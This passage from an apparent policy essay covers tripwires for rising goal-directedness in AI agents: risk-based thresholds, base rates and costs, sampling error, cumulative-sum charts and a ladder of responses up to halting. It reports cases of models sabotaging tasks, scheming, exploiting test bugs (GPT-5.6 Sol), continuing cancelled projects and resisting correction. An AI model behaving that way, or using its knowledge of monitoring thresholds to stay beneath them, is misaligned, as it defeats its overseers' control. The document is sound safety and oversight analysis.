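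A limit on the rise between consecutive releases can miss a large increase that builds up in small steps. Suppose the tripwire trips when the agent's rate exceeds the previous release's by more than 4 percentage points. Five releases that score 2%, 5%, 8%, 11% and 14% would never trip it. The developer can prevent this by comparing each release with the last one that somebody reviewed in full and cleared. If that was the 2% release, the tripwire would trip at the 8% release. The developer should also state the limit as a ratio of odds, as Järviniemi and colleagues recommend for such comparisons.

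Starting from the harm is the most principled option. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, and collects examples from other industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

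Testers can't measure such a risk directly, so *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) translates it into two measurable proxies. A key risk indicator, such as a test score, tracks the danger, and a key control indicator tracks how well the safeguards work. In the paper's fictional example, once a model scores 60% on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, its developer must maintain a certain level of security to keep the chance of about $500 million in damage below 1% a year. Any two of the acceptable risk, the risk indicator and the control indicator determine the third.

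The same reasoning gives a number for the project-management agent. Suppose the company will accept at most 10 serious incidents a year from this behaviour, its customers cancel 100,000 projects a year, and 1 in 500 continuations causes a serious incident. If the agent behaves in use as it does in the simulator, the highest acceptable rate is

10 / (100,000 × 1/500) = 5%.

On these assumptions, the 8% threshold in the original rule was too lenient. If human approval of the agent's actions would prevent three-quarters of the incidents, the acceptable rate with approval in place is 20%. The company now has a lower threshold at which it must introduce approval, and a higher one, 20%, above which approval is no longer enough.

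The 1 in 500 figure is the weak part of this calculation. If the true figure is 1 in 50, the first threshold should be 0.5%. Koessler and colleagues regard unreliable risk estimates as the main limitation of risk thresholds. Anterola and colleagues ran into this problem. For cyberattacks, they had an outside estimate of the total damage (about $500 billion a year, range $100 billion to $1 trillion), but chose most of the other values themselves for illustration. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any threshold. Nobody has data on harm from an AI system's goal pursuit that is even as good as the data on cyberattacks.

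Copying another industry's acceptable risk doesn't settle the threshold either, because acceptable risks vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable likelihoods from one in a million to one in a hundred billion per year. A developer also has to divide the total risk she accepts among the ways her system could do harm. American regulators once allowed rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards, and later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000. The threshold for a goal-directedness tripwire should likewise allow only part of the total risk.

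Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. This advice also applies to propensities. A developer can use a risk calculation to choose an absolute level, and add a limit on how much the propensity may rise in case the calculation is badly wrong. The tripwire trips when the propensity reaches either limit.

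### How far below the level of concern

An alert threshold only gives the developer time to prepare if it is low enough. How low depends on how fast the score is rising, how often she tests and how long the response takes to prepare. Write *L* for the level of concern, *v* for the speed of the rise, *t* for the time between tests and *m* for the preparation time. In the worst case, the score passes the alert threshold *A* the day after a test. The developer finds out after a time *t* and is ready after a further *m*, so she needs

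*A* ≤ *L* − *v*(*t* + *m*).

The project-management agent went from 2% to 11% between January and June, or about 1.8 points a month. Suppose the level of concern is 20%, the company tests every three months, and it needs one month to prepare stronger controls. Then the alert threshold can be no higher than

20 − 1.8 × (3 + 1) = 12.8%.

However, this assumes that the rate rises by the same number of percentage points each month. If the odds grow by the same factor each month instead, they will multiply by about 4.2 in four months, and the alert threshold has to be 5.6%. Two readings fit both patterns equally well, so the company can't yet tell whether it can wait or should already be preparing. Until it has a longer record, the lower threshold is safer.

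The agent's rate might also rise in jumps. It gained nine points in a single release, and another jump of that size from 12% would take it past 20%. Testing partly trained versions would help, because the company would then see several smaller increases. Campos and colleagues want developers to repeat tests each time the computing power used for training grows by a set amount, and also at fixed intervals, since better prompts and tools can change what a finished model does. More frequent tests are often practical. According to the Frontier Model Forum, mostly automated comparisons take days, and fuller tests of a model near a threshold take a few days to a couple of weeks.

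Preparation time is harder to shorten. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the safety practices needed for automated AI research take more than two years to prepare. With *m* at 24 months, the agent's score would rise by nearly 49 points before the company was ready, far more than the distance from zero to the level of concern. No alert threshold can give that much warning, so the company has to start preparing before any test result triggers an alert. The paper accordingly calls its own thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

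The alert threshold should be lowered further to leave some margin for error in the score. Outsiders also often find better ways to elicit a model's behaviour after its release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a buffer for this or treating results as valid only for a limited time. Koessler and colleagues add that the margin should be larger when the harm is severe and irreversible.

### When a trip is worth its cost

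Lowering the threshold makes the tripwire catch more of the systems that need restricting, but also more of those that don't. To find the right balance, we call a system worrying if it needs the restriction and harmless if it doesn't. Let *p* be the base rate, meaning the share of tested systems that are worrying. Let *F* be the loss from a false positive and *M* the loss from a miss.

Suppose a system scores *x*. If the developer restricts it, she pays *F* if it is harmless. If she leaves it alone, she pays *M* if it is worrying. Restricting it is the cheaper choice when

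P(worrying | *x*) · *M* > P(harmless | *x*) · *F*.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the system is worrying after the test equal the odds before it, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how much more often worrying systems get this score than harmless ones do. Rearranging gives the rule: trip when

likelihood ratio of *x* > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*F* / *M*).

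The first factor on the right is the odds against danger, and the second is how bad a false positive is relative to a miss. *Removable Defects* (2026) traces this kind of rule to work by Chow in 1957 and 1970. Equivalently, the developer should act when the probability of danger reaches *F* / (*F* + *M*), a version of the rule that *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies to computer security alerts. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1 in 101. At that threshold, the developer should restrict a system even though it is very probably harmless, much as people evacuate a building for a fire alarm that is usually false.

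A high score isn't enough to justify a trip if harmless systems also score highly. Kaur argues that a red-team test, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, can't distinguish safe models from unsafe ones if it succeeds equally often against both. If 90% of worrying systems fail a test and 85% of harmless ones do too, a failure has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, which would raise a 2% probability of danger to 2.1%.

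For a worked example, suppose testers have put the scores on a scale where harmless systems average 0 and worrying ones average 2. Both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1) and N(2,1), and the base rate is 2%. For these two distributions, the likelihood ratio of a score *x* is exp(2*x* − 2). The odds against danger are 98 to 2, or 49. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false positive, the tripwire should trip when

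exp(2*x* − 2) > 49 / 100, which means *x* > 0.64.

Out of 10,000 systems, 200 are worrying, and this threshold catches 183 of them. It also trips on about 2,550 of the 9,800 harmless ones. So it catches 91% of the worrying systems, but only 7% of its trips are correct. The results for other costs are:

| Cost of a miss, in false positives | Trip above | Worrying systems caught | Harmless systems tripped | Trips that are correct |
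|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.80 | 58% | 4% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 91% | 26% | 7% |
| 1,000 | −0.51 | 99% | 69% | 3% |

A developer can usually respond to the same danger in several ways, at very different costs. Reading more of an agent's logs might cost a thousandth as much as a miss, while halting a popular product for a month might cost a tenth as much. Based on the table, the developer should set a low threshold for reading more logs and a high one for halting the product. With a single threshold for both, the developer would either halt too many harmless systems or leave too many worrying ones without extra monitoring.

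However, *M* should include only the harm that the response would have prevented, so a response that imposes little burden but also achieves little doesn't justify a low threshold. And when the burden is small enough, the developer may as well apply the response to every system. At a ratio of 1,000, the best tripwire causes an average loss equivalent to 0.80 false positives per system tested, with misses counted at their full weight. Restricting every system without a test causes a loss of 0.98, so the improvement may be too small to justify testing.

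The threshold also has to change when the stakes change. *Removable Defects* calls it "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". Suppose the company lets its project-management agent make payments, and a miss now costs 100 times as much as a false positive, up from 10 times. The threshold should fall from 1.80 to 0.64, even though the agent is the same. The company can still set the threshold before the test by writing down in January which threshold will apply to an agent with access to payments and which to an agent without it.

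### Where false positives come from

Long-running coding agents would probably cause many of the false positives. An agent that spends two days moving a company's data to a new system has to retry failed steps, restart crashed processes and leave notes for its later sessions. Testers looking for persistence will find a lot of it, all serving the assigned job.

Long runs also give a test more chances to raise a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines a monitor's false alarm risk as the chance that it flags a safe sequence at any step. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag 2% of safe runs that last 20 steps and 63% of those that last 1,000. As with MEG, testers should therefore compare runs of similar length, or set the limit for a whole run instead of a single step.

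The same thing happens when a tripwire covers several behaviours. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested 23 rules for blocking an agent's actions and counted a clean action as needlessly interrupted if any rule flagged it. If a tripwire watches for all four increases described earlier, from persistence to resistance, and each part trips on 4% of harmless systems, the whole tripwire trips on about 15% of them, assuming the errors are independent.

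Assistants that object but then obey are another likely source of false positives. Suppose a user tells an assistant to delete a set of test data. The assistant objects that a colleague may still need it, asks for confirmation, objects again and then deletes the data. A scorer who counts objections as resistance to correction would give the assistant a high score, although the user was in control throughout. An assistant that points out a mistake before obeying may even be safer than one that obeys at once. Testers can avoid most of these false positives by scoring what the agent finally did and whether it did so within a set time.

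### What false positives cost

The direct cost depends on the response. Suppose the tripwire requires human approval for every action outside the test environment, and the agent takes 50,000 such actions a day. At 30 seconds each, approvals would take 417 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 52 people. Customers also lose much of the speed they were paying for, and some will move to a competitor whose agent may not have been tested this way.

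People also learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false. When 7% of trips are correct, investigators see 14 false positives for every worrying system. After clearing a dozen harmless agents in a row, they may well give the next one a quick look and clear it too. If they investigate only half of the trips properly, they will catch 46% of worrying systems at the threshold of 0.64, instead of 91%. That is worse than the 58% they would catch at the threshold of 1.80 if they investigated every trip properly.

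This is a reason to make the response to a low threshold automatic, so that it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. For example, the Frontier Model Forum says developers may deliberately use a low threshold that sends too many models for further testing, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running extra tests. The people who make the more consequential decisions then see fewer false positives.

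### When nobody knows the base rate or the costs

The decision rule's weak point is that nobody knows two of its numbers, the base rate and the harm from a miss. Developers have tested too few systems that turned out to need restricting to estimate a base rate. Kaur describes the base rates as contested and largely unmeasured even for biological, chemical and similar weapons, which developers have studied for longer. The harm from a miss could range from a customer needing a refund to a catastrophe.

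If the cost of a miss is ten times higher than estimated, the right threshold in the worked example falls from 0.64 to −0.51. If the cost is ten times lower, the threshold rises to 1.80. An error in the base rate has almost the same effect. The threshold should be 1.80 if 0.2% of systems are worrying and −0.61 if 20% are. If the estimates of the base rate and the cost are both ten times too low, the right threshold is −1.76, at which the tripwire trips on 96% of harmless systems. If both are ten times too high, it is 2.96, at which the tripwire catches only 17% of worrying systems. Errors in opposite directions nearly cancel, because the rule depends almost entirely on the base rate multiplied by the cost of a miss.

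So a developer can't use the rule to set a precise threshold, but she can use it to decide whether to err high or low. Suppose she sets the threshold at 0.64. If a miss is really ten times as bad as she assumed, her threshold does more harm than the best one would, by the equivalent of 1.2 false positives per system tested, on average. If a miss is really a tenth as bad, the difference is only 0.15. If she is equally unsure in both directions, she should therefore choose a threshold somewhat lower than her best guess implies.

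She can also choose the threshold by the false positive rate she is willing to tolerate. The false alarm risk in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* depends only on safe cases, so she can estimate hers from past releases that proved harmless, without knowing the base rate. If she is willing to restrict 10% of harmless systems, the threshold in the example is 1.28, which catches 76% of worrying ones.

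The 76% figure still assumes that worrying systems average 2, and she has few or no such systems to check this against. If they average 1, the same threshold catches only 39%. The best available substitute is probably a version of the agent that she has deliberately made more persistent, as in the checks on the measure.

Fixing the false positive rate still requires a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false positive, but it makes that judgement easier to inspect. At a base rate of 2%, a threshold of 1.28 is only right if a miss is about 28 times as bad as a false positive. The developer can publish that ratio and ask whether anyone finds it believable. If a miss could mean an agent taking over a customer's servers, and a false positive means a week's delay, 28 is probably too low.

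Some summary scores hide the same judgement. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* reports Youden's J, the share of dangerous cases caught minus the share of safe cases flagged, partly because it doesn't depend directly on how common dangerous cases are. J is a reasonable way to compare two tests, but a developer who picks the threshold with the highest J is implicitly setting how much worse a miss is than a false positive, using the ratio of harmless systems to worrying ones. If 2% of systems are worrying, she is treating a miss as 49 times worse, even if she doesn't believe it is.

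Another option is to show the results for a range of costs. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which is about allocating donated kidneys, uses a decision rule of this kind and evaluates it at seven cost ratios, chosen in advance, from 0.1 to 9. An AI developer would need a much wider range, perhaps from 10 to 10,000. If a system's score is above the threshold for every ratio in the range, the disagreement about costs doesn't affect the decision. If the score is above the threshold for only some ratios, people at least know that their disagreement is about the cost ratio.

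A company is badly placed to choose the ratio alone. Most false positives harm the company, through delays and lost customers, whereas much of the harm from a miss falls on other people. Koessler and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable. They also warn that companies have an incentive to produce low risk estimates, and suggest that separate assessors each estimate one step on the path to harm. For example, an assessor who estimates only how often a continued project damages a customer's data has less opportunity to steer the final threshold towards the number the sales team wants.

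## Reading a noisy measure

In testing, the June version of the company's project-management agent continued working on 44 of 400 cancelled projects, or 11%, which is above the 8% threshold. Another 400 projects would probably have given a slightly different count, so the company needs to know whether chance alone could have put an acceptable agent over the threshold.

### How many runs a reading needs

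Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, which runs from the lowest to the highest true rate that fits the result. In the exact version, a count at least this high would occur 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the lower end, and a count at least this low would occur 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper end. For 44 continuations in 400 projects, the interval is 8.1% to 14.5%, so the company can be fairly confident that the true rate is above 8%, although with one continuation fewer the interval would have included 8%.

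Smaller tests give much wider intervals. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 3 out of 11 on the situational awareness challenges gives an interval of about 6% to 61%, and its 1 out of 4 on the stealth challenges gives 0.6% to 81%. Repeating the same 11 challenges does little to help predict how the model would do on a new one.

Telling two releases apart takes more runs than one might expect. If their true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of runs needed for each is about

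*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference in either direction between two identical models to 5%. The 0.84 gives the testers an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling 2% from 11% takes about 110 runs per release, so 400 was more than enough for the jump in June. Telling 2% from 4% takes about 1,100, and telling 2% from 3% takes about 3,800.

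These figures assume that the runs are independent, and repeated runs of the same scenario usually aren't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Further runs on those tasks would have added almost no information.

The standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If testers spread 3,800 runs over 17 scenarios, or about 224 each, then even with a ρ of only 0.05 those runs are equivalent to about 310 independent ones. Writing more scenarios is therefore usually better than repeating the existing ones.

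### How much depends on the testers

More runs reduce sampling error, but the way testers set up the test can introduce larger errors that more runs don't reduce. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini models for sabotage in 17 simulated scenarios, with the models working as coding and research agents. Some scenarios gave the agent a reason to protect itself or gain power. In others, sabotage would have helped with a legitimate task in a way the user had not intended.

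A second AI system, the auditor, simulated the surroundings and responded to what the agent did. When the researchers told the auditor only to simulate the setting and watch, the Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. When they told it to provoke misbehaviour, the rate rose to as much as 8%. The auditor's instructions could therefore have determined whether a tripwire set at 5% tripped.

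Single sentences also made a large difference. In one scenario, the model had to summarise a budget spreadsheet containing a recommendation to replace it, and it sabotaged the task in 6.2% of runs. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights reduced the rate to 0.2%. Removing a description of the agent as powerful, agentic and running in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) reduced it further.

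Google DeepMind saw a similar effect in a second set of tests, which used real code from its own safety research. With no added prompt, none of the three Gemini models it tested schemed. The researchers then tried ten prompts that encouraged agency, meaning that they pushed the model towards awareness of its situation or towards pursuing goals. Unless they also gave the model a hidden goal, only two of the ten led to scheming, and only in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. (Seeing no misbehaviour doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. After 400 clean runs, it could still be as high as 0.9%.)

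Lindner and colleagues find that sabotage falls close to zero in more realistic scenarios with fewer nudges, and they attribute many of the cases they saw to overeagerness. This is reassuring about the tested models in ordinary use. But customers also write prompts telling agents to be bold and finish whatever happens, so a developer can't dismiss the higher readings from nudged scenarios as artefacts. It seems best to fix one neutral condition and one provocative condition in advance, each with its own threshold, so that testers can't pick the condition that gives the result they want.

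### Time horizons and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known number that a developer might borrow for a tripwire. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has an AI agent attempt each task six times, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β).

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

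A long horizon is some evidence that an agent can sustain the pursuit of a goal, because METR uses tasks that are hard to split into independent pieces. In debugging a complex system, for example, each fix may reveal a new problem, and an agent that lost track of its aim would fail. But the horizon mainly measures capability. METR assigns the goal, so an agent could finish a two-day task without any tendency to pursue aims of its own. An agent that never gives up will still have a short horizon if it is incompetent.

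In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. The horizon depended mostly on how METR scored this cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
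| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

A tripwire set at 24 hours would therefore have tripped under two of the three scoring rules. Both of the published intervals include 24 hours, so neither result establishes whether the true value is above the threshold. A 24-hour threshold is also too high for these tasks, since METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable. METR didn't treat any of the three figures as robust, and relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

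METR's standard scoring makes sense for a capability measure but would be misleading in a goal-directedness tripwire. An agent that breaks a task's rules to get a better score is acting beyond its authorised scope, which is one of the things the tripwire should catch. If testers count those runs as failures, more cheating can lower the reading. They should count attempts to cheat separately, with their own threshold, and keep the prompts fixed, because METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat.

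Time horizons have other problems even without cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper limit. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that a systematic error in them as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which could turn 11.3 hours into 26.

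Changing the tasks also changes the readings. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks in November. These may make a 24-hour threshold measurable, but a developer would have to retest older models before comparing them with new ones.

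Results on real work can differ too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The 50% horizon on those tasks would probably be about three hours or less.

The trend is more robust than the individual readings. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation. This favours limiting how fast a horizon may rise instead of setting an absolute level. However, equal proportional increases are not equally large steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

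### Testing the same agent many times

A developer who follows the advice to test partly trained versions will take many readings, and each one can trip by accident. If each test has a 5% false positive rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false trip in twenty is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

She could make each test stricter. A false positive rate of 0.26% per test would bring the total back to 5%, but the tests would miss more real increases. If the agent's true rate rises by one standard deviation of the noise in a single reading, the original test catches the rise 26% of the time, and the stricter one only 4%.

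A simple alternative is to require two trips in a row. With the original 5% tests, this gives about a 4.4% chance of a false trip in twenty tests. Another is to average several measures, so that their errors partly cancel. A third is the cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small excesses until they amount to something. If *x*ₜ is the reading at checkpoint *t*, in standard deviations above the normal rate, the running total is

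*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 0.5).

Excesses of less than half a standard deviation don't add to the chart's total, which never goes below zero. If the chart trips when the total exceeds 4, the chance of a false trip in twenty tests is about 5%.

Suppose the company tests nine checkpoints of its agent, and the agent really starts continuing more often at checkpoint 5. Two other measures, of unauthorised actions and of ignored changes to instructions, don't rise. The combined score is the sum of the three readings divided by √3, which makes it as noisy as a single reading. Any single reading or combined score above 1.64 triggers the tripwire.

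| Checkpoint | Continuing after cancellation | Three measures combined | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | **1.8** | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 8 | **1.9** | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 0.8 | **4.3** |

The single test trips falsely at checkpoint 2 and correctly at checkpoint 8. Requiring two trips in a row removes the false trip but also misses the real rise, because only one reading from checkpoint 5 onwards exceeds 1.64. The combined score misses the rise as well, because only one behaviour changed. It would have tripped at checkpoint 5 if the other two measures had also been one standard deviation higher. The cumulative sum trips at checkpoint 9.

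The series is invented, but the chart's advantage on small, lasting rises holds beyond this example. For a rise of one standard deviation, the chart takes about 8 tests on average to trip, while the two-in-a-row rule takes about 19. For a rise of three standard deviations, both take slightly more than two tests. A developer who expects gradual drift should therefore use the chart, and keep a single-test threshold for large jumps. Averaging is most useful when she expects several behaviours to rise together.

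The chart depends on knowing the normal rate. The company measured its January version at 2%, from 8 continuations in 400 runs, but the interval for that result is 0.9% to 3.9%. If the true rate was 3%, an agent that hasn't changed will keep adding to the total until the chart trips. The company should measure the normal rate with several thousand runs before it starts using the chart. All of these methods also assume that errors are independent from one checkpoint to the next. If one badly written scenario causes the false readings, a second trip on that scenario doesn't confirm the first, so at least part of each retest should use new scenarios.

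Retesting can also clear a system that should have tripped. Suppose an agent keeps working on 10% of cancelled projects in the long run. Its measured rate in a test of 400 runs will exceed the 8% threshold about 90% of the time. If the company may run the test three times and keep the lowest result, the chance of exceeding the threshold falls to 72%. The rule should fix the number of extra runs beforehand and require the testers to pool them with the original ones.

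### Deciding when a reading is ambiguous

If the June version had scored 9% instead of 11%, its interval would have been about 6% to 12%, which includes the 8% threshold. Resolving this by testing alone would be expensive, because even if the rate stayed at exactly 9%, the interval would not exclude 8% until about 3,000 runs. The developer therefore needs a rule for such results, written before the test.

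She could trip on the point estimate, meaning the measured rate itself, or on the upper bound of the interval, or only when the lower bound is above the threshold. With 400 runs and a threshold of 8%, these rules trip at measured rates of just over 8%, 5.5% and 11% respectively. The chance that each one trips depends on the agent's true rate:

| True rate | Point estimate | Upper bound | Lower bound |
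|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Under 1% | 8% | Under 1% |
| 6% | 4% | 69% | Under 1% |
| 8% | 45% | 98% | 2% |
| 10% | 90% | Over 99% | 27% |
| 12% | 99% | Over 99% | 75% |

The point estimate is easy to explain, but using it means counting 33 continuations in 400 runs and 330 in 4,000 as equally good evidence. It also clears an agent that is exactly at the threshold about half the time. Using the upper bound almost never misses an agent over the threshold, but it restricts most agents whose true rate is 6%. Using the lower bound protects the company from restricting an acceptable agent, but it clears nearly three-quarters of agents whose true rate is 10%.

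The choice also affects how much testing a company will want to do. Under the upper-bound rule, an agent trips at 3% if the company runs 100 projects and at 7.2% if it runs 4,000, so more testing allows the agent a higher rate without a trip. Under the lower-bound rule, an agent tested on 100 projects doesn't trip until its rate reaches 15%, so a company that wanted to avoid a trip could test less. This is a strong argument against requiring proof that the threshold has been crossed.

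A confidence interval covers only sampling error. A broader rule trips whenever the developer can't rule out a crossing after considering everything that might be wrong with the test, including that the model may have recognised it was being tested. Google DeepMind applies a rule of this kind to its critical capability levels, with a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat models. It could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but ruled this out after further analysis. Such a rule gives the developer a reason to build better tests, but it doesn't specify what evidence is enough, and neither do the company's instrumental reasoning levels.

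Anthropic has had a reading very close to a threshold, though for the speed of AI research rather than goal-directedness. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the company's threshold as the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a narrower estimate, based on benchmark scores, of 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

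The benchmark's point estimate is just below the threshold, but its upper bound is well above it and its lower bound well below. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. More data might not resolve the disagreement, but a rule set in advance, specifying which estimate counts and which end of its range to use, would have.

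A reasonable default is to choose the rule according to how disruptive the response is. For extra monitoring and other restrictions that are easy to reverse, the developer should act when the upper bound crosses the threshold. For a halt, she should use the point estimate from a larger test whose size she fixed in advance. If the testers can't produce a number they are willing to defend, she should apply the easily reversed restrictions anyway and set a date by which someone must either clear the system or order the larger test. If she has already lowered the threshold to allow for sampling error, using the upper bound as well would count that error twice and restrict many more harmless systems than she intended.

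With a 24-hour threshold, this default would have put GPT-5.6 Sol under extra monitoring immediately, since even METR's lowest estimate had an upper bound of 40 hours. It would not have justified a halt, because METR had no larger test that could measure a horizon that long.

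## Deciding what happens when the threshold is crossed

When the June release of the project-management agent scored 11%, the only response available under the company's rule was to require human approval of the agent's actions. A response ladder sets milder or stricter restrictions depending on which behaviour has increased and by how much.

### The rungs

| Rung | Kind of increase it mainly answers | Latest start |
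|---|---|---|
| Added monitoring | Persistence on an assigned task | Before the agent's next long task |
| Restricted autonomy | Action beyond the authorised scope | Two days, or a few hours if the agent can reach outside systems |
| No wider deployment | The same unassigned goal across contexts | Before the company adds a customer, team or tool |
| Halt to internal use or training | Resistance to correction | Within an hour |

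The size of the increase can make the response one level stricter or more lenient. For example, an agent that ignores one stop order in fifty in a simulator probably needs human approval rather than a halt.

Added monitoring requires full records of what the agent did, enough human or software reviewers to go through them, and someone on call who must answer an alert within a fixed time. OpenAI's system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The main cost is computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the increase at about 20% during development, and the company says it will not pass this cost directly to customers. Added monitoring suits an increase in persistence because a more persistent agent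 is usually a better product, so the developer wants to know what the agent does with the extra persistence before reducing it.

Restricted autonomy covers four limits, each with its own cost:

- Shorter tasks leave an agent less time to acquire resources and use them. If the company splits a two-day data migration into four-hour sessions, somebody has to check eleven handovers.
- Fewer tools mean that the agent can't do some of its work. Mint's *When AI goes rogue* reports that OpenAI restricted internet access for certain models on higher-risk tasks.
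- Human approval of all 50,000 daily actions would occupy about 52 people, as calculated earlier. If only the 2% of actions that are hard to undo need approval, one person can do it in about eight hours a day.
- Fewer agents in parallel make the work slower. Cutting ten agents to two makes a job take five times as long if it divides evenly, but reviewers can then keep up with what the agents do.

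These limits suit an agent that exceeds its scope because they narrow what it can reach. A developer can also combine them with monitoring, so that a person steps in only when something looks wrong. IT Brief New Zealand reports that in one OpenAI product, a monitor can pause a long session, and the user then decides whether the model should continue.

A ban on wider deployment requires a list of everyone who has the agent now and a rule against adding to it. Existing customers lose nothing, but the developer loses the revenue from new ones. OpenAI accepted this cost when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The ban suits cases where the agent pursues an unassigned goal across contexts, because testers don't know where the goal will appear next. Removing one tool might not stop the agent from pursuing it. Each new group of customers would also use the agent in settings that nobody has tested.

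Blocking a public release does not stop use inside the company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed within a week in July 2026, both involving internal versions that the public never had. The ban should therefore also cover expansion inside the company. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, usefully lists when to do a fresh check, including before new teams get access, the model gets new tools, or it runs significant internal operations. Google DeepMind is less strict. At its tracked level, the remaining risk must be acceptable before high-risk internal use, but it need not be acceptable before further development.

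A halt requires a way to stop every copy of the agent quickly. OpenAI introduced Control Room for this purpose in November 2026. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that Control Room stops further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction and refuses all requests if the service fails. The developer also has to find out where the model's work has gone. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI wants training teams to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models. Otherwise a company could halt an agent and then train its successor on the agent's output.

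Halting internal use and halting training are separate decisions. A developer can forbid staff to use a model for real work while its training continues in isolation, or stop training and keep the model in storage. If the reading rose during training, it makes sense to stop training first, since further training may strengthen the tendency. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

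A halt is the most expensive response, because computers and staff sit idle while competitors carry on, which is why Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. It suits an agent that resists correction, because the milder responses all assume that the agent will accept limits imposed on it.

### Defaults, names and deadlines

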